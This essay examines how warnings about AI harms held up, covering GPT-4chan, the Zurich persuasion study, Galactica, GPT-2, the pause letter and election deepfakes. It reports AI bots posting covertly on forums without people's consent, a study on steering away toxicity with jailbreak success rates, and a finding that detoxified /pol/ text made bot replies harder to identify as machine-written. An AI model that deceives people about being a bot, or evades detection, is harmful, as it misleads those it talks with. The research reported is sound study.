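The researchers went further than the committee had approved. It had agreed to arguments that appealed to people's values, but the researchers switched to personalized replies without asking permission, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article from the University of Melbourne. Retraction Watch learned that the committee had also made recommendations that the researchers did not follow.

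Oakden-Rayner's claim was also narrower than people might remember. In KCramer's thread, it concerned researchers who "intentionally expose teenagers to generated harmful content" without their consent. The Zurich team was at least trying to avoid harmful comments, whereas Kilcher had trained his model on abuse and let it post unfiltered. The Zurich study therefore doesn't refute Oakden-Rayner, and it is still very unlikely that a board would have approved GPT-4chan as Kilcher ran it. But the study does refute the broader idea that no board would let AI secretly join a conversation with people who hadn't agreed to it. Boards can allow deception when a study would be impossible without it, and the Zurich researchers made that argument.

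The committee seems to have decided that it had been too lenient. A university spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before an experiment starts. Coordinating with communities is a better safeguard than approval alone, because a forum's moderators know what its members would object to.

The consent objection to GPT-4chan holds up best of all. It never depended on what happened later, and the reaction to the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview shows that it wasn't merely a pretext for attacking a provocative YouTuber. Unlike Kilcher, the Zurich researchers had a serious question, an ethics review and a person checking every comment, yet they faced much the same condemnation. Kilcher's defenders can fairly point out that visitors to /pol/ expect bots and abuse, while r/changemyview had a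 rule against AI comments. That makes his deception less of a betrayal, but /pol/ users still hadn't agreed to take part.

### What researchers learned from toxic text

Most of Kilcher's critics accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on 4chan, and later research has provided a better one than any Kilcher offered.

Developers usually filter hateful text out of training data, believing this keeps models from reproducing it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this practice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained small language models, each with about a billion weights, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus different amounts of 4chan posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the posts came from the same archive that Kilcher had used.

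They expected the hateful text to make the models easier to control afterward. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. In a method called steering, researchers find this direction by comparing the numbers for toxic and harmless text, then push the numbers the opposite way while the model writes. Steering works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something useful, because the push then affects both.

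Li and colleagues measured the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the directions are independent and 1 if they are the same. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the model 8 units along some other concept. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions. But in a tiny test model, the overlap for a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has seen almost no hatred may therefore have only a blurred idea of it, mixed up with other things.

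The language models behaved as this theory predicts. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts, and the last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
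| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without that data. With weak steering applied to both, it was much less toxic, and it still predicted text almost as well as before. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity on ToxiGen but made it much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss and represents the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, rose from about 14 without steering to about 25 with strong steering.

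In the steering tests, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. The benefit also appeared with DPO, a common training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, against 38.9 for the clean model. The team also used 200 prompts to try to trick the strongly steered models into giving harmful answers. The prompts worked 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% of the time on the clean one, a gap small enough to be chance.

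These were very small models, and Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right share for themselves. The result also depends on whoever runs the model keeping steering on, since anyone with the weights can switch it off and use the more toxic version.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite /pol/ posts, removing the abuse but keeping any facts, and then fine-tuned a small model on the result. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 92% of quiz questions about those facts. Its replies were also harder to tell from a person's. Another AI failed to recognize 31% of them as machine-written, but caught almost all of the original model's. So a bot can learn to write more like a person from 4chan without learning the hatred, and a filter that looks for slurs wouldn't catch it.

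Both projects strengthen the case for letting researchers use the /pol/ archive and train models on it, but neither needed GPT-4chan itself. Li and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch to control the mixture of training data.

Oakden-Rayner's objection to the free download therefore looks reasonable but less important than it seemed. The download doesn't appear to have caused much harm or helped much research. A registration form would have taken honest researchers a few minutes, so even a small chance of preventing abuse was enough to justify one before the release. Hugging Face's complete block, which came after copies had spread, is harder to defend. One user in KCramer's thread who could no longer download the model wanted it for research, and could have applied for access under Oakden-Rayner's proposal.

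## Whether these critics were checked as strictly as risk proponents

Most of the specific forecasts about Galactica and GPT-4chan failed, though thousands of references invented by other models did end up in journals. Hardly anyone holds these failures against the forecasters, whereas risk proponents constantly hear about their supposed false alarms.

### Accusations of crying wolf

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because new systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too. Victorian doctors worried that train travel drove passengers mad, but it is hard to find anyone who thought it would wipe out humanity. Some people also accuse Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of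 modern AI, of crying wolf. He predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He may be wrong, but nobody can know that before 2043.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos in April 2026 set off another round of criticism. Thomas Germain of the BBC began *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) with the words "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who accused the industry of "wildly overwrought claims" about the destructive potential of its products. RubicOnline (2026), a student news site, went back to GPT-2 and to a Guardian headline with the words "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse". OpenAI's own warning had been about fake news, impersonation and spam, and the headline added the apocalypse.

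Andrey Kurenkov treated GPT-2 more fairly in his essay on GPT-4chan for The Gradient. He accepted that nobody had used GPT-2 to cause harm, but he still rightly cited its gradual release as a precedent that Yannic Kilcher should have considered.

### Later verdicts on the critics of 2022

Galactica's critics have faced some later criticism, mostly from people who sympathized with its makers. Nathan Lambert told Ross Taylor, who led the project, that he was "very on the record saying the backlash was overblown". Lambert's reason was that the field did not yet have clear norms for demos of language models. That is a good excuse for Meta's mistakes, but it is irrelevant to whether fake papers would get into journals. Taylor agreed with him, and Yann LeCun mocked the critics for predicting the end of society, which none of the prominent ones had done. None of the three compared a particular forecast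 with later evidence.

VentureBeat marked the first anniversary of the Galactica demo with an article that quoted Joelle Pineau at length and LeCun more briefly, but none of the critics. The anniversary was an obvious time to ask Michael Black or Gary Marcus how their predictions were holding up. A year was too early for a final answer, but they could have said what evidence would change their minds.

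Marcus has since written, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, that ChatGPT had been implicated in "delusions, suicides, cognitive surrender, mass disinformation, and so much more". He also praised Anthropic for "admirable restraint" in not releasing Mythos to the public, although he later complained of a pattern of scaring people and then selling the product. So he still believes in the wider danger he saw in Galactica, but his new list of harms doesn't show whether Galactica itself deserved to be called an "epochal event".

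The June 2022 arguments over GPT-4chan seem to have had little follow-up. Percy Liang and Rob Reich made no forecast in their letter, so they had none to revisit. Kurenkov and others did warn that releasing the model for download would make hate-speech bots easier to build, and the fair check would be whether anyone had used it to build one.

Somebody may have asked these critics whether their warnings held up. Much of the argument took place on Twitter, where old replies are hard to find and people delete their accounts. A critic could also have admitted a mistake in a lecture or podcast that didn't turn up in a search. The lack of well-known follow-ups shows that the critics' records never became a popular talking point the way OpenAI's did, but not that nobody examined them.

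### Four warnings compared

The best-known alarm about more advanced AI is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization, published in March 2023. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. Here it is next to GPT-2 and the two warnings of 2022:

| Warning | Forecast | By when | Action sought | What happened | Who checked |
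|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Fake papers in journals and, from Marcus, a huge rise in misinformation | No date | Mostly better preparation and more honest advertising | No known fraud with Galactica, but other models put invented references into journals | Researchers audited references, though not to grade the critics |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Easier automated abuse, according to some critics; none in the open letter | No date | Censure of Kilcher and, from some critics, restricted downloads | No documented attack with the model | No known systematic follow-up |
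| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | No date | Gradual release | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | OpenAI, outside researchers and many journalists |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Possible loss of control and floods of propaganda | No date | Six-month pause | No pause and no such catastrophe so far | Many commentators |

None of the four warnings came with a deadline. Black and Marcus were just as vague about dates as risk proponents, though people who make the crying-wolf charge often treat vagueness as a fault specific to risk proponents. OpenAI was the most careful in one respect, because it promised in February 2019 to discuss its decision publicly again in six months, and it did.

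The pause letter is also a poor example of a failed prediction. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, but it didn't say this would happen by 2024 or any other year. Opponents can reasonably argue that a six-month pause would have been pointless or too expensive, but that is a disagreement about policy, and civilization's survival until 2026 doesn't settle it. The people who wanted registered access to GPT-4chan were also recommending a policy rather than making a prediction.

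### ChatGPT's warmer welcome

ChatGPT came out less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demo, and it made things up too. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI admitted this in its launch announcement and said fixing the problem would be "challenging". By November 2023, about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

This was partly a double standard. Taylor told Lambert that a better model would not have saved Galactica, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, when false stories had spread on Facebook. He thought a company with less "reputational baggage" was bound to start the boom in language models. He also attributed much of ChatGPT's success to its chat format.

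Taylor has an obvious interest in blaming the audience, but he has a point. Andrew Ng noticed something similar in 2022, when Stability AI got much less criticism than Meta for a release with few safeguards. Pineau went further and told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Galactica scored 26% on TruthfulQA, against 21% for GPT-3, which slightly supports her claim, but that test covers popular misconceptions, not invented references.

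The products differed, though. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and decline some requests, while Galactica was a base model. Meta had also promised that Galactica could organize science, and Carl Bergstrom had objected to that promise. He had less reason to object to ChatGPT, a general chatbot that OpenAI said often got things wrong.

The public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT isn't evidence against the critics, because people can love a tool that causes trouble for others, such as journal editors who have to check its references. Its popularity does show that millions of people thought a fluent, unreliable program was worth using, which Galactica's harshest critics had not expected. Marcus, at least, hasn't gone easy on OpenAI, since he has criticized ChatGPT for years.

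### How forecasts of AI disinformation fared

Harm-based warnings have been strictly tested in one area, elections, where the forecasts were often dramatic. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported estimates that AI could "soon account for 99% or more of all information on the internet". It also reported that many experts considered the resulting rise in misinformation nearly certain and more imminent than the existential threats making headlines.

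Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that these fears were overblown. They considered three ways in which AI might make misinformation worse:

- People could produce more of it, because AI makes it cheap. But false stories were already cheap and plentiful, and most people read very few of them. A small group of strong partisans reads most of them and goes looking for more.
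- AI could make it more convincing. But people who spread falsehoods could already do that with tools such as Photoshop. If they chose not to, it might be because a more reliable-looking fake would be less accessible, less appealing or seemingly less authentic.
- AI could tailor it to each reader. But producers still had to get their message in front of those readers, and personalized political ads had shown small effects at best.

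They also made an arithmetical argument. Suppose people read 50 reliable stories for every false one. If AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, they read an extra half a story. False news would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as much. Simon and his co-authors put the required ratio between 20 and 100. This is a strong argument about the average reader, but a weaker one about an extremist who reads mostly false stories. It also relies on evidence from rich democracies, as they acknowledged.

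*Misinformation reloaded* set aside the possibility that AI would mislead people who had no wish to deceive anyone, which was Black's main fear about Galactica. It found no clear way for such mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society. They have since spread through scientific publishing, as researchers copy invented references into papers and reviewers miss most of them. This may or may not be a significant risk to society, but the paper is of limited use against Galactica's critics because it left out their best argument.

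#### The 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, so those elections were a good test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections in 2024. They reported in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a synthetic copy of it to talk to voters.

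They estimated that producing something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars for each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI content in false claims about the US election.

The most famous deepfake of that year was a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a voice impersonator could have recorded it. But PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. So AI did lower the price. That mattered little in this case, because the same recording could be played to everyone, but it would matter more for someone who wanted a different message for every voter.

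PolitiFact's main finding was that AI had not driven two of the campaign's biggest falsehoods, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. It also quoted a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, looked back on the same elections and concluded that the predicted effects had not appeared, mostly because voters are hard to persuade. In one experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effect was tiny. AI can reduce the cost of writing such ads, but they still have to persuade people who ignore ads. Several experiments found that conversations with a chatbot did change people's opinions, but a propagandist would have trouble getting people to talk to one.

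Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay were assessing predictions they had opposed from the start, so they had some reason to want a particular answer. WIRED's collection could also have missed the most successful deceptions, because nobody would have identified them as fakes. But these researchers had said in advance what they expected, and they later checked whether it had happened. Kapoor and Narayanan even corrected their essay after noticing that they had described half of the cases as "most". The critics of Galactica would have been easier to assess if one of them had also gone back to check their predictions.

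Kapoor and Narayanan's essay lists past false alarms, starting with GPT-2 in 2019 and moving on to Meta's Llama in 2023. Galactica and GPT-4chan aren't on the list, which makes sense because the essay is about politics, but their absence also shows how such lists come to omit them. People remember GPT-2 as the first scare and Llama as the first big open model, and overlook the 2022 scandals that came between them.

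#### Newer evidence

AI has become more common in politics since then. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. The researchers' software classed 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as wholly or partly AI-made, and the amount of AI content generally rose over the period. Campaigns rarely disclosed their use of AI, and the researchers found no disclosure in any of the 505 posts they checked that had apparently AI-made images.

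The figure for images may be too high. The researchers tested their detector on 170 AI images and 170 others, and false alarms made up 5.2% of the whole sample. That is about 18 images, so the detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the images that weren't AI. At that rate, it would flag about 10% of campaign photos even if no campaign used AI. It flagged only 6.1%, so its false alarm rate must be lower on campaign photos than in the test, but nobody knows how much lower. Some of the 505 posts may therefore have had no AI use to disclose. The figure for text deserves more confidence because independent evaluations had found that the text detector gave few false alarms.

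Either way, these figures are far from 99%. Campaign material is a tiny part of the internet, so the figures can't refute the estimate in Axios, but they are a reason to be wary of it. Using AI is also not deceptive in itself. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to reduce legal and reputational risks. The people who defend elections had mostly expected fakes meant to pass as real.

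The US midterms of 2026 were a harder test, because the tools were far better. In October, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described a wave of AI attack ads, and Gueorguieva and her colleagues cite an estimate that campaigns and their allies spent nearly $80 million to broadcast AI ads that cycle. After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) gave a much calmer assessment. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race in Texas. One victory proves little, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes, but it is not the kind of result people expected when they predicted that AI would decide elections.

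The evidence of successful deception is better outside campaign advertising. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories for them. The operatives tried to place almost 100 stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, which Meta could not have done if the operatives had used a downloaded copy of Galactica.

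Whether Marcus was right to forecast a "gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation" therefore depends on what he meant by flow. If he meant how much people can produce, he was probably right, because nearly anyone can now make a convincing fake in minutes. The election research is evidence against him if he meant how much false material reaches people and changes their minds. Warnings about AI disinformation in general have thus been tested against quite a lot of data. Most risk proponents have not been checked as strictly, since there are no elections or archives in which researchers could count failed attempts at an AI takeover.

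### Reasons to judge the two groups differently

Critics of Galactica could post screenshots of its errors. Risk proponents mostly argue about systems that don't exist yet, so they have to rely on theory, experiments on weaker models and forecasts of progress. It's reasonable to trust someone's account of a problem more when they can show it to you, but that extra trust shouldn't extend to predictions they make alongside it.

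The critics of 2022 also asked for less. Meta could close a demo in an afternoon, while a pause in training would have interrupted the main business of several large companies. By the decision rule for restrictions, a cheap action needs a lower chance of harm to justify it. Rearranged, the rule says that an action is worthwhile if

p > C / (L × r),

where p is the chance of harm, C the cost of acting, L the size of the harm and r the share prevented. To take made-up numbers, suppose that closing a demo costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a harm of 10 units. The chance of harm has to be above 20%. If a pause costs 1,000 units and would prevent half of a harm of 1,000,000, the chance has to be above only 0.2%.

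So the higher cost of what risk proponents want doesn't by itself justify more suspicion of them, because they also think the stakes are far higher. Their opponents reply that a large enough L can justify anything. That's a fair worry, and the answer is to require evidence for p and r as well. A pause that every company ignored would have an r of zero, so no value of L would make it worthwhile.

The size of the harm also affects what a track record can look like. If critics warn about bad references every year, researchers can count references and find that the critics were right in some years and wrong in others. Someone who warns about human extinction can't build up a record like that, because as long as anyone is alive to check, the warnings won't have come true. This doesn't make the warnings correct, and it is frustrating for anyone who wants to test them. But years without a catastrophe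 are weaker evidence against someone who gave extinction only a small chance in each of them.

Motive is another reason to be suspicious of risk proponents, and probably the most popular one. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, and a warning that their product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. The critics of Galactica had nothing similar to sell, although Marcus's reputation depends partly on being right about AI's faults. The suspicion fits a company that withholds a model and puts it on sale two months later, but not an academic who wants a pause, because a pause would leave fewer products to advertise.

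The most ordinary explanation for the difference may be that people look up an old warning when the same person or company issues a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic keep announcing powerful models, so journalists keep bringing up the GPT-2 warning. Galactica's successor at Meta was Llama, and Galactica's prominent critics did not campaign against it in the same way, so nobody had much reason to check their record. This doesn't justify the unequal treatment, because Marcus still regularly warns the public about AI, and his forecasts about Galactica are as relevant to his record as the GPT-2 warning is to OpenAI's.

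### Who signed the letter about GPT-4chan

All of this assumes that critics of present harms and risk proponents are two separate groups. The list of people who signed Liang and Reich's letter suggests otherwise. These are six of the 360 who had signed by 5 July 2022:

| Signatory | Position in July 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Signed the pause letter |
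| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy staff at OpenAI | Led *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in human extinction |
| Tristan Harris | President of the Center for Humane Technology | Signed the pause letter |
| Arvind Narayanan | Professor at Princeton | Argued that AI is a "normal technology" |
| Alex Hanna | Director of research at the DAIR Institute | Wrote *The AI Con* with Emily Bender |
| Joelle Pineau | A head of Meta's AI research lab | Her lab released Galactica in November |

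Hanna and Kokotajlo disagree about nearly everything to do with the future of AI, but both thought Kilcher had behaved badly. This was easy to agree on because the letter was about secretly posting hateful text, and signing it required no opinion on superintelligence. The list doesn't prove that the signatories shared a view of AI risk, but it does make it hard to say that the people who condemned GPT-4chan and the people who worry about catastrophe are separate groups.

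It wasn't hypocritical of Pineau to condemn Kilcher's deception and approve a demo that turned out to be badly prepared. Kilcher had hidden from people that they were talking to bots, while Meta told everyone that Galactica was a language model. Her signature still looks awkward in hindsight, because she and at least six other people from Meta signed five months before the company's own scandal.

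The pause letter also mixed the two kinds of warning. It asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" just before raising the loss of control, and its first footnote cited the "stochastic parrots" paper. Marcus signed the letter. Within days, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written the "stochastic parrots" paper, published a reply through the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on what companies were already doing to people.

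Prominent people on each side disagree, mainly about which dangers deserve attention first. Some of the best-known critics of present harms accused risk proponents of fearmongering, which is close to accusing them of crying wolf. They were entitled to, but the accusation raises the question of how their own side's warnings had turned out. Narayanan partly addressed that question when he tested the forecasts of election disinformation. He, Liang and other researchers also argued in the 2024 paper that anyone who warns about an open model should show what it adds to the danger. Narayanan and Liang had both condemned GPT-4chan, and many of the warnings about it would not have met this standard.
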